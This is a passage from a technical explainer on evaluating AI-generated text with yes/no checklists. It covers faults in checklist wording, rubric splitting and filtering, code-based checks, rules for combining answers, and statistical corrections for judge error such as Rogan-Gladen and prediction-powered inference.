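| Does the pair apply to this case? | Is the explanation related to the sentences? | Does the first sentence say that the woman is playing a violin? |
| Does the pair support the label? | Does the explanation justify the label well? | Using only the first sentence and the fact that every violin is an instrument, can you conclude that a woman is playing an instrument? |

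The first bad wording doesn't specify which words are the right ones. The second joins two conditions, so a "no" could mean that either one failed. Almost anything about music would be "related" to the sentences, and "well" is a matter of degree, but the checker can only answer yes or no.

The better version of the first question also catches pairs that the program extracted in the wrong order. The last question assumes the fact is true, so it stays separate from the second. Despite the word "only", the model's answer may still rely on other information about violins. The evaluator can test for this by replacing the fact with an irrelevant one, such as "every violin is made of wood", and checking whether the answer changes to "no".

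Testing questions on known failures is good practice. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which builds simulated work tasks for AI agents, links each requirement to a success condition and to the evidence that would show the condition was met. Before using a set of checks, the system tests it on a reference solution and on some deliberately faulty ones.

### Eight ways a checklist can fail

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, had three experts criticise 85 checklists from five collections, some written by people and some generated by models. GPT-5.2 proposed categories for the complaints, and the experts revised them until further checklists produced no new kinds of fault. They ended up with eight. The last two columns show the share of checklists with each fault:

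| Fault | Example or meaning | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "Clear and sufficiently detailed", with no definition | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | One item for clear, accurate, concise and engaging | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no answer key | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Academic citations required in a haiku | 63.2% | 20.0% |
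| Missing criteria | No check for the subject line an email needs | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundant | Separate items for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Good and bad texts get nearly the same score | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | 0.0% | 13.3% |

Generated checklists were more often vague or bundled several conditions, while human-written ones were more often too strict or aimed at the wrong thing. Qi and colleagues suggest having a model draft a broad list and an expert refine it. The percentages appear to come from only 19 human-written and 30 generated checklists, so small differences mean little. The two groups also came from different collections, so different tasks may explain part of the contrast.

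*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies these categories to medical benchmarks, separates faults in single questions from faults in the whole list. A reviewer can find a vague or bundled question by reading the questions one at a time, but can only notice a missing requirement by comparing the whole list with the task.

Models are not yet reliable at reviewing checklists. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the definitions and examples and compared its findings with the experts' labels. Its F1 was 0.86 for subjective wording, 0.44 for ungrounded questions and zero for hackable checklists. Flagging every checklist for subjective wording would score almost as well, about 0.85, if 73% of checklists contain it, as in the two groups above combined.

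Harmful questions are also hard to recognize by reading them. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists do not always improve a model's evaluations, and that even unhelpful items often overlap with ones people wrote. This is a problem for measures such as "rubric recall" in *RubricBench* (2026), the share of human-written requirements that at least one generated question matches. Recall can be high even when the questions do not improve the evaluation.

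### Splitting coarse questions and removing bad ones

A poor checklist can make a judge less accurate than having no checklist. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the better of two answers to a difficult question. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a checklist, and 42.9% of the time with a checklist it had written from the prompt alone.

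That is worse than chance. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic questions that add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also contribute, since two answers that pass the same generic questions get the same score, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

Their repair has three steps:

1. A model writes a first checklist after seeing the prompt and eight sample answers.
2. If more than two of the sample answers satisfy a question, the model splits it into finer ones, because a question that most answers pass does little to separate them.
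3. Two filters discard questions that overlap with others, and questions that favour an answer from the weak model Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o.

The model keeps splitting and filtering until the filters have rejected more than a set number of proposals (15 in the main experiments). On JudgeBench, the average checklist grew from 7.4 questions to about 20.

Shen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for removing overlap. Let μ be a question's edge, meaning how strongly its answer leans towards the better text on average. Suppose that m equally weighted questions all have the same edge and the same noise variance σ², and that the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ. Their upper bound on the probability of choosing the wrong text then shrinks as this ratio grows:

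ratio = m × μ² / (σ² × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ))

Increasing the number of questions from 7 to 20 nearly triples the ratio if the questions are uncorrelated, but raises it by only 9% if their correlation is 0.5. A question that favours worse texts has a negative edge and lowers the total, which is why the second filter exists.

The table gives accuracy in percent for two judges. PPE is a larger collection of human preferences between chatbot answers.

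| Checklist | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split and filtered | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench rose 17.7 points, from 55.6% to 73.3%. Showing the model sample answers before it wrote its questions accounted for 11.2 of those points. Splitting and filtering the questions added 3.2 points, or about 11 of the 350 pairs, and new weights added the rest. In the other three columns, the judge did slightly worse with sample answers alone than with no checklist, and splitting and filtering moved it ahead.

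The method also needs good sample answers. The main results used answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Shen and colleagues replaced Gemini's answers with ones from a small Llama model, accuracy with equal weights dropped from 70.0% to 54.3%, just below GPT-4o's accuracy without a checklist. The second filter also relies on the stronger model having written the better answer, so it could discard a question that exposes a mistake typical of GPT-4o.

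GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, but newer models still write many questions that evaluators end up discarding. For their Portuguese benchmark, Malaquias Junior and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 12,920 yes/no criteria, using the same generation prompt in translation and three strong reference answers per conversation. They then tested the criteria on the output of 16 models and removed four kinds:

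- trivial criteria, which every model passed
- impossible criteria, which every model failed
- misaligned criteria, which the two best models failed and the worst passed
- unstable criteria, whose answer changed when the same judge repeated the evaluation

This removed 34.9% of the criteria, and the authors froze the rest. The average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking grew by 47%, which they describe as better discriminative power. Much of that increase could come from dividing scores by a smaller total. Criteria that all models pass, or all models fail, add nothing to the difference between two models, but they do count in the total that the score is divided by. If all the removed criteria had been of this kind, the gap would have grown by 54% without any new information.

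Whether to remove trivial criteria also depends on the purpose. They are useless for ranking today's models, but a safety requirement that every current model meets may still be worth checking because the next model might not meet it.

### Leaving some questions to code

Some requirements can be checked without a language model. A judging prompt in *OpenRubrics* (2025) defines a requirement as objective if someone can verify it without an opinion. Its examples include word limits, valid JSON (a common data format) and required sections. "Be engaging" and "write clearly" are subjective.

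A short program can count words or search for a required term, and it gives the same answer every time. But it needs an exact definition of what to check. Qi and colleagues point out that "exactly 20 pages" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the formatting. A word limit similarly needs a rule for counting hyphenated words.

*VerIF* (2025) compares checking requirements with code, with a language model (QwQ-32B), and with both. Code was more accurate on length, format and keywords, and the model was more accurate on style and content. These results support the combined method, which uses the more accurate checker for each group of requirements.

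*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates the division between checks by code and checks by a model. A language model lists the constraints in an instruction and writes a logical formula for how they fit together, such as "A, and either B or C". It then writes a Python program for each constraint that code can check and a short model prompt for each of the others. If a program still crashes after three attempts to repair it, a model checks that constraint instead. A logic solver then combines the results and identifies any constraint that the text violates.

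The system significantly outperformed checking by language models alone on a benchmark of 820 labelled examples. Its weak point is that if the model misreads the instruction, the program can run without errors but test the wrong thing. Translating explanations into logic has the same weakness.

Model-written code also needs testing against labelled examples. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) had models write small sets of Python checks to predict whether an output was correct, then improve them over 20 rounds by studying their errors. On an instruction-following benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first set of checks had an F1 of 29.4, and its final set had 81.5. The final set still had an F1 of 79.5 on answers from a model not used in those rounds.

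Other sets of checks transferred poorly. GPT-5.4's checks for function calling, where a model has to call software tools correctly, improved from 30.1 to 85.1 on the examples that guided the search. They scored 49.7 on the other model's answers, no better than the first draft.

Code can help with only one of the four violin questions. It can check whether the word "violin" occurs in the first sentence, and a match is good evidence that the pair applies. If there is no match, a model should answer the question, because the sentence may use a synonym.

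## Combining the answers and correcting for the checker's errors

The evaluator needs a rule for turning the checker's answers into a score or a verdict. The same wrong answer can change the result slightly under one rule and reverse it under another.

### Rules for combining answers

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 123 tasks that require finding financial figures online and calculating with them. One task asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of US social media advertising revenue. The checklist for this task has seven questions worth 100 points in total. Two questions about the sources are worth 10 points each, two about the figures to find are worth 30 and 20, and three about the sum, the percentage and the final answer are worth 10 each.

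Suppose a model finds all the right figures but adds up Meta's four quarters incorrectly. The percentage and the final answer are then wrong too, so one slip costs three answers:

| Rule | How it works | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes | Divide the number of yes answers by the number of questions | 4/7, or 57% |
| Weighted share | Divide the points earned by the points available | 70/100, or 70% |
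| All must hold | A single "no" fails the text | Fail |
| Any may hold | A single "yes" passes the text | Pass |
| Logical formula | Join the questions with "and", "or" and "not" | Depends on the formula |

The simplest rule is to score a text by its share of yes answers, as Lee and colleagues do in CheckEval. Passing a text if any one answer is yes would make no sense for the Meta checklist, but it works when the requirements are interchangeable, such as citing one of two equally good sources.

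A weighted share can also include penalties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which a yes to a question with a negative weight lowers the score, but negative weights don't count towards the points available. If the weights are 5, 3, 2 and −4, a text with four yes answers scores (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) turns a weighted score into a verdict by adding a pass mark.

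Equal weights count overlapping questions more than once. They can also let several questions about style outweigh one about factual correctness, according to *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026). But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) combined the same answers in different ways and found no consistent improvement. The reweighting method of Shen and colleagues gained 0.27 percentage points with one judge and nothing with another. The simplest version in that test already gave each question an importance from 1 to 5, so the result is little evidence that equal weights are harmless.

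The choice of rule can change a ranking. These are four of the models that Wang and colleagues tested:

| Model | Share of yes | Weighted share | All must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.59% | 87.61% | 69.11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.45% | 85.92% | 71.54% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.45% | 80.83% | 59.35% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.31% | 81.23% | 61.79% |

Kimi K3 beats Qwen3.8-Flash on the share of yes answers but loses on the other two measures. The order of the top two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also depends on the measure, but missing outputs may explain that. GPT-5.6 Sol had no valid output for six tasks and Claude Opus 5 had none for one, and Wang and colleagues counted these as failures. Counting only the tasks each model completed, the weighted shares would be 90.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.3% for Claude Opus 5, so GPT-5.6 Sol would also lead on that measure.

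### Turning a policy into a formula

Some standards don't fit a count. For example, a benefits policy may require one condition plus either of two others. Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, built a system that turns such policies into formulas. Given a policy, a person's situation and a question about it, the system answers yes or no, asks for more information, or marks the question as irrelevant. For relevant questions, it works in four steps:

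1. Llama 3 70B splits the policy into yes/no questions, guided by 20 examples.
2. The model writes several formulas that join the questions. A program groups the logically equivalent ones and picks the shortest from the largest group.
3. A smaller model, trained to recognise entailment, answers each question with "yes", "no" or "maybe". "Maybe" means that the description of the situation doesn't settle the question.
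4. A program calculates the result.

The program ranks "no" below "maybe" and "maybe" below "yes". "And" takes the lowest value among its parts, and "or" takes the highest. "Not" swaps "yes" and "no" but leaves "maybe" unchanged.

One of the policies offers help to repair or replace a primary residence or personal property. As an illustration, its formula could be:

Q0 and (Q1 or Q2)

Here Q0 is a condition that the conversation has already settled, Q1 asks about the residence, and Q2 asks about the property. If Q0 is "yes" and the others are "maybe", the result is "maybe", and the system asks the person about the residence. If the person answers "yes", that settles the result, and the system doesn't need an answer to Q2.

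Llama 3 70B had more trouble writing the questions than combining them into a formula. When it was given the questions, its formula was equivalent to the human-written one in about 92% of 193 examples. When it also had to write the questions, the figure fell to between 40% and 45%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since a different but sensible way of splitting the policy into questions can produce a formula that doesn't match the human-written one.

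Erwin and colleagues also inspected 160 of the system's wrong decisions. They traced 29% to the formula, 28% to the answers and 19% to the questions, and judged 36% of the decisions defensible after all. The language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 system by Su and colleagues, which also joins constraints in a formula, did better than language models alone.

### How errors change the share of yes

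Suppose a set of texts has 1,000 requirements and meets 600 of them. A checker with a TPR of 0.95 marks 570 of the 600 as met. If its TNR is 0.80, it also wrongly accepts 20% of the 400 unmet requirements, or 80. The checker therefore reports 650 requirements as met, which is 65% instead of the true 60%.

In general, if p is the true share:

observed share = TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p)

The checker can also understate the share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two kinds of error cancel when the true share, p, equals (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR), which for this checker is 0.20/0.25, or 0.80. The reported share is too high when p is below 0.80 and too low when p is above it. For example, if the true share is 1.00, the checker reports 0.95.

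Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (observed share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45/0.75, which recovers 0.60. It also works for a weighted share with positive weights, as long as the evaluator calculates TPR and TNR with the same weights.

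The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that answers at random. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the observed share. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and 10 points when J is 0.10.

The correction matters most when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to detect similar pairs of items from different reviewers of the same paper. On labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so it wrongly accepted about 3% of the dissimilar pairs. If it classified 5% of a large set of pairs as similar, the corrected share would be only about 2%. This estimate would be uncertain, because three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-acceptance rate from about 1% to 9%.

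### Errors when every requirement must hold

Under the "all must hold" rule, one wrong "no" rejects a good text. If the same checker, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80, applies a checklist of ten requirements and its errors are independent, a text that meets all ten passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A text that fails exactly one passes with probability 0.20 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.13.

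If a collection contains equal numbers of these two kinds of text, the checker passes 36% of them, although 50% should pass. About one in six of the texts that pass has a defect.

Allowing one "no" raises the pass rate from 60% to 91% for texts that meet every requirement, but also from 13% to 69% for texts that fail one. Passing that many faulty texts may be acceptable if the requirements are minor, but not if the failed one is essential.

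"Any may hold" has the opposite weakness. If a text meets none of ten alternatives, the checker accepts at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.80¹⁰, or about 0.89. A formula that combines the two rules can have both weaknesses. For Q0 and (Q1 or Q2), a text that meets only Q0 should fail, but it passes with probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.80²), or about 0.34.

These figures change if errors tend to occur together, as they can when one unclear passage affects several answers. In the extreme case, the checker accepts either all the requirements a text meets or none of them. A fully compliant text then passes with probability 0.95 instead of 0.60. A text that fails one requirement passes with probability 0.19 if wrongly accepting that requirement is independent of the other errors, and at most 0.20 if it isn't.

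Correlated errors don't change the expected share of yes answers, but they make the score of a single text less certain. If the errors in ten answers all have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, the average of the ten answers is as noisy as the average of about 2.7 independent answers.

Adding checkers also helps less when their errors are correlated. *AsymmetryZero* lets a panel of models vote on a requirement and counts it as met only if more than half vote "yes". If three checkers each have a TNR of 0.80 and err independently, the panel would wrongly accept an unmet requirement about 10% of the time, compared with 20% for a single checker. If all three make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20%.

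### When the checker is more lenient to one system

If TPR and TNR are the same for two systems, and J is above 0, checker errors shrink the expected gap between them but cannot reverse it. Different error rates can. In this example, the TPR is 0.95 for both systems, but the checker is more lenient to system B:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True share met | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| TNR | 0.90 | 0.70 |
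| Observed share | 0.695 | 0.723 |
| Corrected with a shared TNR of 0.80 | 0.660 | 0.697 |
| Corrected with each system's own TNR | 0.700 | 0.650 |

System A is better by five points, but the checker scores B almost three points higher. Correcting both scores with the average TNR widens B's false lead, because it divides the gap by 0.75. Only correcting each system's score with its own TNR restores the right order.

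*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two small open models answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

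Separate corrections removed the false lead but left an interval from about −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful for a comparison. A judge with a J of 0.09 provides little information, whichever correction formula is used.

Testing whether the judge has similar error rates on both systems doesn't fully remove the risk of a misleading comparison. On mathematics questions, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the difference in J was small and its interval included zero. The two models were practically tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting TPR, TNR and J separately for each system, with intervals.

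### How many human labels the correction needs

To estimate TPR and TNR, people label a random sample of the items the checker has answered, and the evaluator compares their labels with the checker's answers.

Each rate is estimated from only part of the sample. Suppose the sample contains 20 unmet requirements and the checker rejects 16. The estimated TNR is 0.80, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. With an observed share of 0.65 and a TPR of 0.95, those limits give corrected shares of 0.43 and 0.66. If the sample contained 200 unmet requirements and the checker rejected 160, the corrected share would range from 0.57 to 0.63.

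Unmet requirements may be rare. If they make up a tenth of all requirements, people have to label about 200 items to find 20. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten met and ten unmet requirements, then adding more of whichever kind would narrow the final interval most. This method only helps an evaluator who can find more of that kind without labelling everything, for example in an existing collection.

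The same paper gives an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval shorter than 0.1, but the example is unusually favourable. Its TPR of 0.90, TNR of 0.70 and observed share of 0.30 give a corrected share of exactly 0, so the method cuts off the lower half of the interval. With an observed share of 0.50, the same formula gives a length of about 0.21 for 200 labels, and shortening the interval to 0.1 would take nearly 900 labels.

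In that case, it would be better to ignore the checker. If people labelled 200 random items and counted the yes answers, the interval would be about 0.13 wide. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats this simple count. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and the true share must not be too close to 0 or 1. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was good enough. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another collection of chatbot answers.

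These calculations treat every label as independent, but labels for questions about the same text often aren't. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole texts when calculating the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples 82 papers this way because its 65,704 pairs are far from independent.

The rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for the verdict before the written critique, instead of after it, raised TPR and lowered TNR. An evaluator who changes the prompt therefore has to measure both rates again.

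### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, skips TPR and TNR. It measures how far the checker's share is from the human share on a labelled sample, and subtracts that difference from the checker's share on the remaining items:

estimate = checker's share on unlabelled items − (checker's share on labelled items − human share on labelled items)

Suppose people mark 60 of 100 labelled requirements as met and the checker marks 65. If the checker marks 66% of the unlabelled requirements as met, the corrected estimate is 66% − (65% − 60%), or 61%.

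A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the checker counts:

estimate = human share + λ × (checker's share on unlabelled items − checker's share on labelled items)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the checker. The method chooses λ from the data, so a poor checker gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the checker is perfect. The table applies their variance formulas to the checker with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80. It assumes a true share of 0.60, 100 random human labels and a very large number of unlabelled items:

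| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.9 points |
| PPI | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.1 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimator is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the error rates, not as direct evidence of the share of met requirements.

That becomes an advantage when the labelled sample isn't representative. Suppose 40% of the labelled requirements are met, compared with 60% of the rest, while TPR and TNR stay the same. The checker reports 0.50 on the labelled items, which is 0.10 too high, and PPI subtracts this 0.10 from 0.65 to get 0.55. Rogan-Gladen still gives the correct 0.60. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason, for example when an evaluator reuses old labels on new texts.

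PPI cannot make up for a weak checker. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in length for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. But the human labels alone would give intervals of about 0.24 to 0.26, so using the judges does not seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ put the right model ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

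Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for estimating the benefit in advance:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the checker's answers and the human labels. The checker in the table has a ρ² of about 0.59, so 100 labels among 2,000 items would be equivalent to about 229 labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using. The guidance also calls for 30 or more random labels for each system in a comparison, and never fewer than 15. Those labels should not be used to improve the prompt, because the checker would then look more accurate on them than it is on other items.

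The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes/no answers, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81, but tests on its uncorrected answers found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Wang and colleagues measured almost the same kappa, 0.816, for the checker in *FinFIRST*. Kappa doesn't measure whether the errors favour one model, so even a high kappa isn't enough to trust a close ranking.

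A checker that matches all 30 human labels in a sample could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. PPI would treat it as flawless, so Arawjo suggests adding two invented errors per system, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

Most PPI methods also assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings where the choice does depend on them, such as when an evaluator collects more human votes on the models that are hardest to tell apart.

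Arawjo also uses synthetic data with a known bias to show how a correction can change a conclusion. A judge scored each text in 60 pairs out of 25 to compare a plain-writing prompt with the original. The judge favoured longer texts, and the new prompt produced shorter ones. The raw scores showed no real difference, with the new prompt 0.08 points behind. The correction used 15 labelled pairs and did not require anyone to identify the judge's preference for length. It put the new prompt 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32 that included the true gain of 1.5.

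## Split questions compared with one overall score

A checklist takes more work to write and more computation to run than a single rating, so an evaluator needs to know whether it makes the model a better judge. The fairest test is to have one model judge the same texts twice, once with an overall score and once with yes/no questions, and compare both results with human ratings.

### CheckEval on twelve models

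Lee and colleagues ran this test for CheckEval on 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The texts were 1,600 news summaries from SummEval and a set of chatbot replies from Topical-Chat. People had rated both on several dimensions, such as coherence or naturalness. Each dimension had its own checklist of 20 to 35 questions. For comparison, the same models also gave overall scores using the *G-EVAL* prompt and SEEval, a similar prompt that asks for a short explanation before the rating.

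In one example, a person mentions a concert so loud that seismic monitors picked it up, and the chatbot replies that it has heard about this and thinks it was cool. Human raters gave the reply full marks for naturalness, while *G-EVAL* gave it 2 out of 5. The reply got a "yes" on seven of the eight checklist questions and a "no" on whether every sentence related directly to the topic.

The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human ratings, first for *G-EVAL* and then for the checklists:

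| Model | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.64 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 → 0.45 | 0.58 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.46 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.55 |

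SEEval's average correlation on SummEval was 0.41, little better than *G-EVAL*'s. On Topical-Chat, the checklists lowered the correlation for two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Small.

Three models, Mistral-Small, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, account for nearly two-thirds of the gain on SummEval. Their overall scores matched human ratings least well to begin with. The other nine models had much less to gain because their overall scores were already better, and they improved by 0.04 on average. The setup may explain GPT-4o's weak overall scores, which matched human ratings less well than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini on both collections and on QAGS, a test of factual consistency.

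Checklists made a cheap model more useful. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini nearly matched GPT-4o when both used a checklist, and judging all the summaries cost about $1.30 instead of $22.

### Agreement between models

Lee and colleagues also measured how well the 12 models agreed with one another, and report that checklists raised average agreement by 0.45. That number matches the rise in Krippendorff's alpha over *G-EVAL*, averaged across several overlapping groups of models. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. For all 12 models together, alpha rose by 0.39 on both collections. Kappa rose by 0.29 on SummEval and by only 0.11 on Topical-Chat.

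The kappa figures are probably more reliable than the alpha figures. When every rater answers yes or no on every item, alpha and this version of kappa should be almost identical, and for the checklists they are. But when Lee and colleagues converted the *G-EVAL* ratings to yes/no, the three largest open models had an alpha of 0.01 and a kappa of 0.57 on Topical-Chat. At least one of those values is probably wrong, and if the alpha is wrong, the 0.45 is too high.

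The conversion also reduced the checklists' lead in kappa, to about 0.20 on SummEval and 0.06 on Topical-Chat. Lee and colleagues conclude that the answer format does not explain the whole difference. However, the checklist figures apparently measure agreement on single questions, such as whether the names are spelled correctly, not on the final scores. Models may agree more easily on such a question than on a fluency rating.

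Agreement between judges rose similarly with models from 2026. In OpenBioRQ, the collection of unsolved biomedical questions, Jeong first had model judges score answers on a few abstract dimensions, and the Spearman correlation between judges' scores was 0.35. It rose to 0.82 when the judges used frozen checklists. When Jeong replaced the usual judge with Claude Opus 4.7, no model's share of solved questions changed by more than 4.1 points, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

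The judges in that comparison answered smaller questions, but they also received a list of what a good answer to each research question should contain. The list could raise agreement even without the smaller questions. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos, line breaks and synonyms to rating prompts to see how much the ratings of seven models shifted. When they gave GPT-4o more detailed instructions, its ratings became more stable on four of the five dimensions of Topical-Chat, although it still gave one rating per dimension.

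Jeong has not yet compared the checklist scores with the judgement of human experts, so the 0.82 is evidence of consistency only.

### Newer comparisons with human judgement

*Ask, Don't Judge*, from 2026, reports that BinEval matches or outperforms *G-EVAL* and the older evaluator UniEval on SummEval, Topical-Chat and QAGS, with its strongest results on QAGS. Earlier model judges often give so many texts the top score that borderline and good texts look alike. The paper also reports that BinEval's scores were distributed more like human scores and better separated borderline texts from clearly flawed ones.

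The largest gain comes from law. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, introduced DeCE, which needs an expert's reference answer to each legal question. A model turns the essential parts of the reference answer into requirements, and DeCE calculates two shares:

- Recall is the share of the requirements that the answer meets.
- Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer supports.

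A formula then combines them, with more weight on recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

An answer with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.55, while one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 scores 0.78. Missing content therefore lowers the score more than unsupported claims do.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on a language model from Thomson Reuters, compare DeCE with other methods, using the judgement of four legal experts as the standard:

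| Method | Spearman correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.76 |
| Single overall score | 0.37 |
| *G-EVAL* | 0.34 |
| RAGChecker, which also works claim by claim | 0.31 |

RAGChecker's low result suggests that splitting alone doesn't explain DeCE's lead. Basing the requirements on an expert's answer probably matters more, especially the distinction between what an answer must contain and what is merely helpful. When experts audited the generated requirements, they revised only about 12% of them. But someone has to write a reference answer for every question, which is often the expensive part.

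The 0.76 may also be slightly too high. Chen, Parker and colleagues chose the recall-weighted formula partly because recall matched the experts' judgements better than precision did in their data. A fairer test would fix the formula first, then apply it to new questions.

A 2026 test from Apple (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, *SESSE*) found that split questions were no more accurate than one overall judgement. It used RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The researchers collected cases in which a model's overall judgement was wrong and had the model write small questions based on these mistakes. Each question asks which answer is better on one point, and the model replies "A", "B" or "not applicable". The answer with the most votes wins.

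They tested both methods on 1,000 new pairs. The accuracies leave out pairs on which the votes tied:

| Model | Overall judgement | Split questions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant, but the two weaker models did significantly worse with split questions. Leaving out ties favours split questions. If each tie counted as half a correct answer, Qwen2-VL-7B would score about 63% with split questions, compared with 69% for its overall judgement on all pairs.

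The full set of questions also needed about 282 calls to the model for each pair, compared with one for an overall judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash did just as well with a fifth of the questions. In return for the extra calls, an evaluator gets a record of votes that shows which points decided the result.

### Generated checklists and selective use

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model should use a checklist every time or only when its judgements are inconsistent. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, for example by making them shorter or longer or revising its own first draft. Eight models, from ones with about 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, then judged each item ten times. In the selective version, a model used the checklist only if its ten judgements without one disagreed by more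 than a set amount.

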